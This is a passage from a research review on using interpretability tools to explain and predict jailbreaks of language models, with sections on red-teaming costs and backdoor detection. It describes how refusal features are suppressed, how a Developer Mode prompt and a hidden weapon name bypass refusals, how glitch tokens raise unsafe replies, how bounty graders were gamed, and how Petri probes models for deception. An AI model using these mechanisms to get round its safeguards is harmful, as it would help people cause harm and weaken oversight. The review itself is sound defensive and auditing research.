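In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that some of these features become active only after others fail. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected SAE features that point along the refusal direction in two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept those whose removal substantially changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do. Removing the features they kept made Llama answer about 70% of the prompts and Gemma about 33%.

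Many of the features in these sets (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts in question but served as backups. When the team switched off only the active features, the inactive ones became active and helped restore the refusal. This produced fewer successful jailbreaks than switching off the whole set, with 372 instead of about 600 for Llama and 103 instead of about 280 for Gemma. Interpretability researchers call this backup behavior the hydra effect.

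The team also strengthened the backup features during ordinary conversations. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma replied, "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question." The same experiment on Llama produced broken sentences with a stray "no", so the evidence that these features promote refusal is stronger for Gemma.

Backup features make it risky to judge a feature by switching off only that feature. An auditor may see no effect and dismiss a feature that the model depends on whenever another one fails. Siu and colleagues saw something similar with larger parts of the network. When they removed the refusal direction only from components outside their selected set, 1.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemma 2 2B and 34.6% on Qwen3-4B. Swain and Dutta may have found large effects from single features because most of their features are in the last fifth of the network,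 where few later features can compensate.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

All of these studies average over many prompts, which can hide differences in how attacks work. Kumar and Ahuja developed a method called LOCA that instead explains a single jailbreak, by looking for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations that would make the jailbreak fail.

LOCA compares the jailbreak with the original request that the model refused. For each token *i* in the jailbreak and each SAE direction *v*, it estimates how much closer the model's prediction of the first word of its reply would come to the prediction for the refused request:

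estimated change in the gap = (slope of the gap along *v* at token *i*) × (difference between the two prompts along *v*)

The gap is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. LOCA picks the token and direction with the largest estimated reduction in the gap and sets the activation along that direction to its value in the refused prompt. It then recalculates everything before choosing the next change, because one change can make another unnecessary.

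On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers brought back the first word of the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, but only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task mostly failed even after 20 changes.

One of their clearest examples is a jailbreak that told Llama it was in "Developer Mode" and asked how to get firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 made the model refuse: strengthening a feature that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active when people ask for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja interpret this to mean that the prompt suppressed a refusal feature and also made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

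The same jailbreak was much less clear in layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes, including two to a feature for full stops in texts about chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely, but the model refused. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that feature.

A set of changes that restores refusal may also not be the only explanation. LOCA matches words in the refused prompt to words in the jailbreak, and random matching worked about as well as careful matching. The changes therefore don't depend much on where the reference values come from, which makes a detailed word-by-word explanation harder to trust. The method can also misclassify a jailbreak as a refusal because it checks only the first word of the reply. In about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks, the harmful reply and the original refusal began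 with the same word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers another. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in the initial letters of other words, then asked how to make the weapon. The model assembled the name letter by letter without first representing the request as dangerous, and it was already answering by the time it had written the name. Features that keep a sentence grammatical helped the answer continue, and the model refused only when it reached a new sentence.

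This case doesn't fit the suppression account, because the prompt gave the safety features nothing to respond to until it was too late. Prakash and colleagues point out that the study covers only one prompt and doesn't reach a definitive explanation. Promptfoo, a company that sells tools for testing AI applications, summarises a 2026 paper that describes a different mechanism in Llama 2 7B. The attack led from a harmless topic to a harmful request and worked on 4 of 30 prompt pairs. Attribution graphs linked the successes to a change in the path through the network, not just to weaker safety features.

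### Starting from the harmful words

The Haiku prompt worked by hiding the dangerous word. Most jailbreaks contain the harmful words in plain text, so an analyst can start from them. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, using 265 harmful prompts and Gemma 2 2B. They had another AI model identify the harmful concepts in an unsafe reply and turned each concept into a direction in activation space. They then found the prompt tokens whose activations pointed the same way, collected the SAE features most active on those tokens, and strengthened those features in groups of up to three.

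An AI judge rated 17.4% of the resulting replies as more harmful than the model's normal reply. When the team rewrote the prompts to be harmless and strengthened the same features, the figure was 6.0%. Starting from only the token closest to a harmful concept worked about as well as using all the tokens, so an analyst could keep the search small.

The comparison shows that the effect depends on the prompt, but not that it is specific to these features. To show that, the team would have needed to strengthen randomly chosen features on the same harmful prompts, as Swain and Dutta did. Gemma 2 2B is also a base model, so it lacks the safety training that a jailbreak is supposed to defeat. The method had only limited effect on the chat version of the larger Gemma 2 9B, which has had that training.

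### New prompts, new attacks and other models

An auditor would most like to know which untried prompts will succeed. LOCA can't predict this because it starts from a jailbreak that has already worked. CAP measurements can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.788 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.719 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.546 and 0.453 for the refusal direction. But the models had refused the harmful prompts used in that test, so the result doesn't show whether CAP can identify prompts that will bypass refusal.

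In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper trained classifiers to predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, using 10,800 attempts by 35 methods. The classifiers were accurate on methods they had seen in training but often did poorly on new ones. This suggests that different attacks succeed for different internal reasons, which weakens the case for defending a model by guarding a few shared internal states.

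Results from steering are more hopeful. Assogba and colleagues chose their features using only five wrapper attacks, then tested them against held-out attacks, including PAIR. The table gives the safety scores under PAIR, where 1 is completely safe. The columns differ in how far the team let each model's score drop on any of three tests, which cover knowledge, following instructions and fluency. Plain steering uses a difference of averages without an SAE.

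| Model | No defence | SAE features, loss up to 10 points | SAE features, loss up to 25 points | Plain steering, loss up to 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The features clearly generalize to an attack that wasn't used to choose them. However, the gain on Gemma 2 9B is small, and the larger gains elsewhere come with a considerable loss of usefulness, mostly in following instructions.

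This is consistent with the poor results on prediction. Steering the model towards refusal can stop an attack without undoing whatever the attack did, so the same steering may work against jailbreaks with different causes. Predicting whether an untried prompt will succeed requires knowing the cause. For an audit, a successful steering defence is therefore only weak evidence that anyone has explained the jailbreaks it stops.

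Findings about individual features don't carry over directly to other models, because each model has its own SAE or transcoder with its own feature numbering. Even the general pattern can reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, the safety features Swain and Dutta found tend to push the model towards refusal, but in Qwen3-8B the highest-scoring ones point away from the refusal direction. Results are steadier within one model. When they repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B with a different set of harmful prompts, 33 of the 39 features they found were the same.

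Results also vary with the SAE used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Two auditors with different SAEs could examine the same jailbreak and write quite different reports, and both could be right about which interventions work.

### Reading the features

The descriptions of SAE features usually come from Neuronpedia, a public website where an AI model has summarised the texts that activate each feature most strongly. For the features that matter in jailbreaks, these summaries are often hard to make sense of. The top feature for Llama in Assogba and colleagues' ranking concerns freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but others in the top ten have labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java programming. The musician feature makes more sense given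 that many of the texts that activate it mention dangerous behaviour, but the researchers found no pattern in the second-ranked feature. They conclude that using single features to explain behaviour "remains quite challenging".

Das and colleagues had the same trouble. Strengthening three features made the model much more willing to help with financial crime, but the features' labels were about weather forecasts, computer graphics code and mathematical symbols.

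Prakash and colleagues asked three human annotators to read each feature's description and its most strongly activating examples, then choose the categories of harm it seemed to represent. Only 13.42% of the annotators' majority answers matched the categories of prompts on which the feature was active. An auditor who searched the descriptions for dangerous-sounding words would therefore miss most of the features that matter for refusal.

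The texts used to write the labels may be part of the problem. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's features much easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, and they attribute this to the chat data used to train Llama's SAE. A feature that matters mainly in conversations will be hard to label from web pages and code.

Auditors can also describe a feature by what changes when it is switched off. Swain and Dutta had an AI model summarise how replies changed when they switched off each of ten features in Gemma 2 2B. One feature affected requests for classified, medical or otherwise confidential information, and switching it off broke 85% of refusals in an early experiment. The broadest of the ten covered nearly every category of harm, and switching it off broke 49%. An auditor can check such a description by writing new requests for confidential information and seeing whether switching off the feature affects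 them more than it affects other harmful requests.

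## Predicting weaknesses that nobody has reported

The feature studies of jailbreaks all start from an attack that already works. An auditor would like to find something wrong inside a model first, then use it to work out an attack that nobody has tried. Researchers have done this with image classifiers and with a peculiar class of tokens in language models, but there seems to be no clear case yet for jailbreaks.

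### What would count as a discovery

It is easy to overstate what an interpretability tool has found, so the standard of proof should be strict. A discovery has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone predicted the behaviour from the weights or activations before seeing it in the model's outputs.
2. The prediction led to an ordinary input, such as a text or picture that any user could supply.
3. That input causes the behaviour in the unmodified model.
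4. Nobody had already reported the weakness.

Many impressive results fail at least one of these tests. Prakash and colleagues removed SAE features, found that the models stopped refusing, and called the result a jailbreak, but a user can't remove a feature by writing a prompt. Exploiting the weakness that Zhong and Raghunathan exposed in circuit breakers also requires access to the weights.

Novelty is the hardest condition to judge. A newly written jailbreak prompt exploits an old weakness if it works by putting a harmful request in gentler words. The useful discovery for an audit is a kind of input that earlier tests didn't cover.

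### Tokens the model never learned

The best example in language models involves tokens that the model has learned almost nothing about. Developers choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before they train the model, often using different text. A string can be common enough in the text used to choose the vocabulary to get its own token, but hardly appear in the training text.

The famous example, which meets all four conditions, is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jessica Rumbelow found it and others like it by looking at embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token at the start of its computation. Some tokens had embeddings unusually close to the average of all the embeddings, and when she and a colleague put those tokens into prompts, GPT-3 behaved very oddly.

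Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the idea into a systematic search. They look for two traces that a lack of training leaves in the weights. The first comes from weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a token never appears in the training text, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and after *n* steps the length of its embedding is

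length = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × starting length

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00003 and training lasts 100,000 steps, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Unusually short embeddings are therefore suspicious, provided the developer applied weight decay to them.

The second trace is in the matrix that scores possible next tokens, which has one row per token. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that would have been wrong. An unused token is always wrong, so the rows for unused tokens all drift in much the same direction. To find that direction, the auditor averages the rows of a few tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and calls the result *u*. For any other token *t* with row *U*ₜ,

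distance = 1 − (*U*ₜ · *u*) / (‖*U*ₜ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A distance near 0 means that the row points the same way as the unused ones.

Neither trace proves that a token causes trouble, so Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. For Llama 3 8B, 556 of the 2,540 candidates met this criterion.

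For OLMo, an open model, they also tested the entire vocabulary, which shows how much the embeddings helped.

| Tokens tested on OLMo | Number tested | Confirmed as under-trained | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% picked out from the weights | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| The whole vocabulary | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

Using the weights to choose which 2% of the vocabulary to test uncovered about 92% of these tokens, with a fiftieth of the prompts needed to test the whole vocabulary. A random 2% would have contained about four of them.

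But testing every token found more weaknesses than the embedding statistics did, and it needed no access to the weights. The vocabulary is small enough to test in full, as it is for one-token triggers. An auditor most needs the weights for longer inputs, which are too numerous to test exhaustively, but the embedding statistics apply only to single tokens.

### From open weights to GPT-5

The weights are more useful when they reveal something about a model whose weights are secret. In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. GPT-5 uses that vocabulary too, so unusual embeddings in the open models may point to tokens that cause problems in GPT-5.

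In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) tried to predict unreported weaknesses. One of the tokens this led to was the Abkhaz word for "population". When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

Finke then took Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, most of them fragments of spam from gambling and adult websites, and asked several models to translate each one and name its language. GPT-5 failed all four attempts on 19 of the 49 tokens listed. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the strings aren't especially hard. The press had already reported the junk in OpenAI's vocabulary, but earlier coverage was mostly about the tokenizer, not how models respond to these tokens.

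The troublesome Chinese and Abkhaz tokens had unusually long embeddings, the reverse of what Land and Bartolo's reasoning suggests. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but nearly all of these were reserved tokens and stray bytes. Common English words such as "code" and "accordingly" also had unusually long embeddings, so Finke had to filter for text in other scripts. A commenter on the post fairly objected that embedding length mixes together many factors and isn't conclusive by itself, which is why the prompting matters. With GPT-2 the clue was closeness to the average embedding, and an auditor of the next model may have to look for a different clue again.

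### Glitch tokens in 2026

Under-trained tokens are the main source of glitch tokens, which are tokens that make a model's output inconsistent with its input. Newer models still have them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. In one example, a model given "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts, although Fort Awesome is an icon library. The model answers correctly if someone adds a space.

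They report far higher rates than Land and Bartolo because they define glitch tokens much more broadly. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary are glitch tokens. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens qualified only because the model miscounted their characters, which is weak evidence of a security problem.

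Tang and colleagues give a better reason to worry about glitch tokens. They inserted the tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests. When they broke most of the glitch tokens into shorter, normal ones without changing the text, the rate fell to 6.1%. Most of the unsafe replies must therefore have depended on how the tokenizer split the text, which makes glitch tokens a security problem. However, the team found the tokens by prompting, so this is evidence that the weakness is exploitable, but not that examining the models' internals revealed it first.

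*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) uses only the model's weights, with no prompts or trusted base model. Its method applies SVD to the matrix that scores the next token and takes five lines of code. On the larger gpt-oss model, it picked out a Chinese glitch token. That token was already well known among Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, so the result is a useful check of the method but not a discovery.

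Miyashita also found groups of offensive words in both the base and chat versions of a small Qwen model, and wants developers to run such a scan before every release. The scan requires so few resources that developers have little reason to skip it. However, it can't show that any prompt would make the model produce those words, and a model can encode a word without being likely to output it.

Strange replies can have causes other than bad tokens. Tang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 5 as a current model with glitch tokens, based on Hruss's (2026) post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. Hruss had noticed, while using the model and without examining its internals, that a short phrase referring to some text "below", with no text following it, produced very strange answers. But Hruss attributes these answers to the model treating the phrase as an unfinished document and continuing it.

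### Two precedents from image models

As early as 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced a map of the combinations of neurons that an image classifier commonly uses, with a generated picture for each combination. People could look through the pictures for a particular class to see what the network associated with it. The pictures for "great white shark" included one that looked like a baseball, presumably because red stitching on white leather resembles gums and teeth.

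To test this, the researchers pasted a small picture of a baseball into the corner of a photo of a grey whale, and the classifier changed its label to great white shark. MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?* reports that Chris Olah, one of the researchers, didn't expect saboteurs to bother with the trick, since automatic methods could already generate subtler attacks. Still, the researchers had predicted the weakness from the model's internals, and they could explain the prediction in a sentence.

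The second precedent is from 2021, when OpenAI researchers studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They found neurons that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. If the neuron didn't distinguish the two, drawing dollar signs over another object should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The researchers tried this on a picture of a poodle, and it worked. In the best-known demonstration, which anyone with a pen could repeat, a handwritten label reading "iPod" made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

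In both cases, the researchers could turn what they saw inside the model almost directly into an input. If a neuron responds to baseballs, an attacker can paste a baseball into a picture without changing the rest of it. It is harder to add one thing to a text without changing anything else.

### Testing the tools on planted flaws

An auditor can't learn how often a tool fails from its famous successes, so researchers also test the tools on planted flaws. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested them on an image classifier with 12 planted triggers of three types.

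Casper and colleagues tested two families of tools. Attribution tools highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the model's answer. They can reveal a trigger only if the auditor already has an image containing it, and finding such an image is most of the problem. Even with such images, the 16 attribution tools often failed to highlight the trigger. Feature synthesis tools generate pictures from the network itself, without test images, so they could in principle reveal a trigger that nobody has seen. The researchers compared seven of these tools by showing people the pictures and asking them to identify the trigger.

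A follow-up competition invited new tools for the same job. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe four entries that together set a new record on the benchmark, but they conclude that it is still difficult to help people diagnose planted triggers reliably. The tests probably overstate how well the tools would do in an audit, because the triggers were designed to be things a person could recognise and name, and natural flaws may not be.

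Results were more discouraging in a 2023 competition where entrants had to recover triggers that the organisers had planted in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods reached about 0.16 on recall, which measured how well their answers matched the real triggers. Randomly sampled sentences that resembled the example triggers did about as well.

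Yet the second score was much easier to raise. Many strings set off the planted behaviour although nobody had chosen them as triggers, and entrants had difficulty telling these from the real ones. Such strings are still useful to an auditor, who needs to know about any string that causes harm, whoever put it there. But the entrants found them one at a time by searching for anything that worked, and had no explanation of which others would work.

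### From a change inside the model to a text

Researchers can now make a language model misbehave in many ways by changing its activations. They very rarely go on to find a text that has the same effect, mostly because text gives much coarser control.

Suppose a request has a strength of 4 on a feature for harm and 5 on a feature for its topic, and the model refuses whenever harm is above 2. A researcher with the weights can set harm to 1 and leave the topic at 5. Someone who can only rewrite the request may not find any wording that gives those two values. One wording might give 3 and 5, and the model still refuses. Another might give 1 and 1, and the model answers, but the text no longer asks for the same thing.

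A real model computes thousands of numbers for every token at every layer. There are far too many possible prompts to search, yet they produce only scattered points in the continuous space of those numbers, so a researcher who changes the numbers by hand will usually create a state that no prompt produces. Backup features make an equivalent prompt even harder to find, because it would also have to keep those features inactive.

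*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a post from 2025, comes close to making a prediction that someone could test with text. Its authors wanted to know which early features lead Gemma 2 2B to refuse. They measured how a small change in layer 5 would affect the refusal direction in layer 15, then compared that slope with each SAE feature's direction *d*:

influence on refusal = (slope of refusal with respect to the layer-5 activations) · *d*

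The model normally answers the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". The most influential feature for this prompt concerned sexual content, and strengthening it made the model refuse on the grounds that it couldn't generate sexually explicit material. A question about testing a new bacterium had an influential feature for infectious disease, and a question about getting paid by a client had one for scams. Randomly chosen features had less effect.

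These results suggest that a model might refuse an innocent request worded to activate one of these features. Someone could exploit this, for example by adding a sentence to a document so that a model declines to process it. The post covers only three prompts, all written to be borderline, and leaves working back from features to new prompts for later. The prediction is untested, and confirming it would require writing such a prompt and finding that the unmodified model refuses it.

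A weakness found inside a model can sometimes be turned into text that exploits it. *LARGO* (2025) describes an attack that searches for a vector inside the model that leads to a harmful answer, then converts the vector into readable text. To check whether any odd paragraph might confuse a model into answering, the researchers converted random vectors in the same way. The resulting paragraphs read much like the real ones but worked far less often, only 2.0% to 5.5% of the time. The conversion therefore preserved some of what the search found. However, the attack works without anyone understanding the vector, and the text doesn't explain what weakness it exploits.

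### SAE features and new jailbreaks

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have used SAE features to find a new kind of jailbreak that works as plain text on an unmodified language model. The tools have been available throughout 2025 and 2026, and people have had strong incentives to look.

The nearest candidate is *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025), which uses SAE features to produce new adversarial texts. It starts with texts that already worked as attacks and alters the features most active on them. This could help a red team produce more variants, but it is closer to extending a known weakness than to finding an unreported one.

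*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) develops attacks, and its authors had tried SAEs, but it reports only that SAEs "might be useful", first of all for finding bias in refusal directions and probes. Its successful attacks used those simpler tools instead. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) also presents a jailbreak method and uses SAEs, which it describes as resources for mechanistic analysis.

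Attribution graphs haven't given auditors a way to predict weaknesses either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether three measurements taken from the graphs could predict which attacks on Llama 2 would succeed. None had a significant relationship with success, though only 4 of the 30 attacks worked, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

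The lack of a published case is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be. Developers may have used SAE features to find jailbreaks and fixed them without publishing them, and researchers may have described an attack without saying that features led them to it. Still, people clearly identified glitch tokens within weeks of looking, using embedding statistics that are much simpler than an SAE. If SAE features routinely exposed new jailbreaks, somebody would probably have shown one by now.

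### Attackers can use the same feedback

An attacker can benefit from a model's internals without understanding the model. Someone trying prompts through a chat window learns little from a refusal, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt look the same. An attacker who can read the activations can see that one failed prompt came closer than another, and use that to choose what to try next.

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) published an attack of this type in *LatentBreak*. It rewords a harmful request, choosing the wordings that make the model's activations most similar to those for harmless requests. The resulting prompts read naturally, so they can get past the filters for improbable text that catch many older automated attacks. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks* reports that its method generates jailbreaks in "seconds to minutes" even on robust models.

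Both methods produce ordinary text that works on an unmodified model, and both require internal access. They find more examples of a well-known weakness, that a model may answer a request in one wording and refuse it in another, rather than discovering a new one. That is enough for an attacker, but a developer who wants to close the weakness would need to know which other wordings share it. The examples are still useful for training, and a related method perturbs activations directly during training.

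Publishing the weights therefore gives outside auditors and attackers the same tools at the same time. While the weights are secret, the developer can search with feedback that outsiders lack and fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone else finds them. Publication ends that advantage, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Secrecy also protects less if the developer has released a related model, since Finke needed only the weights of gpt-oss to find words that GPT-5 couldn't repeat.

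## What black-box red teaming costs and what it covers

Testers can find weaknesses in a model without its weights by sending it prompts, reading the replies and changing the prompts until something goes wrong. This is called black-box red teaming, and an audit of the weights is only worth paying for if it adds something that red teaming doesn't provide.

Black-box testing sets a high standard for weight audits to meet. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, its red teamers have found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. OpenAI gives this as a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks in its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards. A serious hacking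 operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each one would have to work much harder and would get worse results.

### Human testers, automated attackers and Petri

In the simplest arrangement, a small team of specialists spends hours or days on one system. They produce a working prompt or strategy and a record of how long it took to find. UK AISI's team often works with the developers, who can then try to fix the weakness.

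A bounty programme invites many more people and pays for results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran to test a new defence made up of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and replies and block dangerous ones. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and asked them to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part.

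Developers also use AI models as attackers. An early example is PAIR, the rewriting attack that Swain and Dutta used. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that a PAIR jailbreak took about twenty queries and 34 seconds, and cost about three cents. The targets were models such as Vicuna and Llama 2, so these figures are now only of historical interest. OpenAI's current attacker is GPT-Red. Automated attackers produce thousands of prompts and a success rate, and developers can use the prompts to train models and to retest later ones. A model might learn to resist only the attacker it trained against. For this reason, half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

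Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for a wider range of bad behaviour. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to check whether a model will hide a mistake from its user. An AI model called the auditor turns the instruction into a scenario and talks to the target model, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the transcripts for problems such as deception and flattery, so people can read the worst ones first.

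Petri is suited to finding hidden behaviours, for which testers have no list of forbidden questions. Its findings are only leads, because someone still has to read the transcript and decide whether the behaviour is really bad or the auditor pushed the target into it.

### How testers judge success

It is easy to see that a model has answered a forbidden question, but harder to tell whether the answer would help anyone do harm. In the bounty programme, a model without safety training first answered each question. Another model turned those answers into a list of key details, and a grader counted how many appeared in each jailbroken answer. An answer passed if its score was at least half the average for the model without safety training.

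The most successful participants mostly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the grading.

An attack that gets past every filter can also produce poor answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks that split a request into pieces and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

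Without an agreed way to grade results, a claimed jailbreak can end in a dispute. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have broken the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging a claim about its own product.

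### Hours, queries and dollars

Anthropic's programmes provide the most detailed cost figures. In the table, an answer counts as useful if it passes the grader's half-score test. The first two rows describe the same programme at two levels of success, and the other four come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System under attack | What counts as a finding | Total effort | Findings | Effort per finding |
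|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | Useful answers to all 10 questions | 4,720 hours, $95,000 | 0 | No finding |
| Prototype classifiers | Useful answers to more than 6 of 10 | 4,720 hours, $95,000 | 9 | 520 hours, $10,600 |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Useful answers to more than 5 of 8 | 695,000 queries | 13 | 53,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads both together | Useful answers to more than 5 of 8 | 226,000 queries | 2 | 113,000 queries |
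| Two classifiers in sequence | Useful answers to more than 5 of 8 | 569,000 queries | 5 | 114,000 queries |
| Production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Useful answers to more than 5 of 8 | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | 1 | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours |

The hours are estimated from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for the first programme. The $95,000 payout was about $20 an hour, not counting Anthropic's staff time. That is low for skilled security work, so participants in effect donated much of their time. Later programmes raised the top reward to as much as $35,000.

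The production system has the lowest rate of findings, but a single finding is thin evidence. At the rate in the table's third row, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 findings. The probability of getting one or none would then be

*e*^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So even if the new system were no better than the old one, there would be about a 12% chance of a result this good. The calculation treats queries as independent, but they aren't, because one person may send thousands while developing a single attack.

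UK AISI's figures look much lower. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, using an attack that was already public. A system released six months later took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5.

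Much of the gap arises because UK AISI reports how long a successful expert took, while the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's production system cover all attempts. The person who made the one serious finding against that system reported spending 30 hours on it, and the other attempts found nothing as serious. A developer planning a bounty programme should budget for the total, but the time to success is more relevant to judging how long a system would withstand a skilled attacker.

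A public demo of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025 shows how much red-teaming results can vary. The Decoder reports that one participant had passed all eight levels after six days, by which time participants had worked about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. Four people eventually passed all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their attacks to be universal. The earlier programme used more hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but its prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

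Automated searches can cost far more than the bounties. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from a model's ordinary traffic and the model handles all of them safely. The same calculation as for the 13 clean models in Microsoft's scanner test gives the highest failure rate *f* still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

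*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one ordinary prompt in 1,000 causes a failure. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

The bound covers only prompts drawn in the same way, and a backdoor shows how little that can mean. If the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible sequences is

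128,000³ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵

The probability that 3,000 random sequences include the trigger is about 1 in 700 billion, so the model would almost certainly pass. The 0.1% bound would be correct, since the model fails on far fewer than 0.1% of random sequences, but an attacker who knew the trigger could make the model fail every time.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't have to guess the trigger this way, but it needs the model files.

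Attackers start from a prompt that has worked before and revise it based on the model's replies, rather than sampling at random. Even a little feedback can greatly shorten the search. If a model reacted visibly to each correct token of the trigger, an attacker could find the tokens one at a time in at most 3 × 128,000 = 384,000 attempts. A well-made backdoor gives no such feedback, although some of the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied did react to part of a trigger. Jailbreak attempts often do get feedback, because a model may answer part of a request or object to a particular phrase.

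OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra give an attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. The company also reports results on 1,810 attacks from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan. These attacks hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

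An average like 8.5% can describe different systems. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, each of the 15 attempts would succeed about 0.6% of the time, since 1 − 0.994¹⁵ is roughly 8.5%. The average would be the same if the attack always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others. In that case the developer would have a short list of serious holes to fix.

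### Counting attack categories instead

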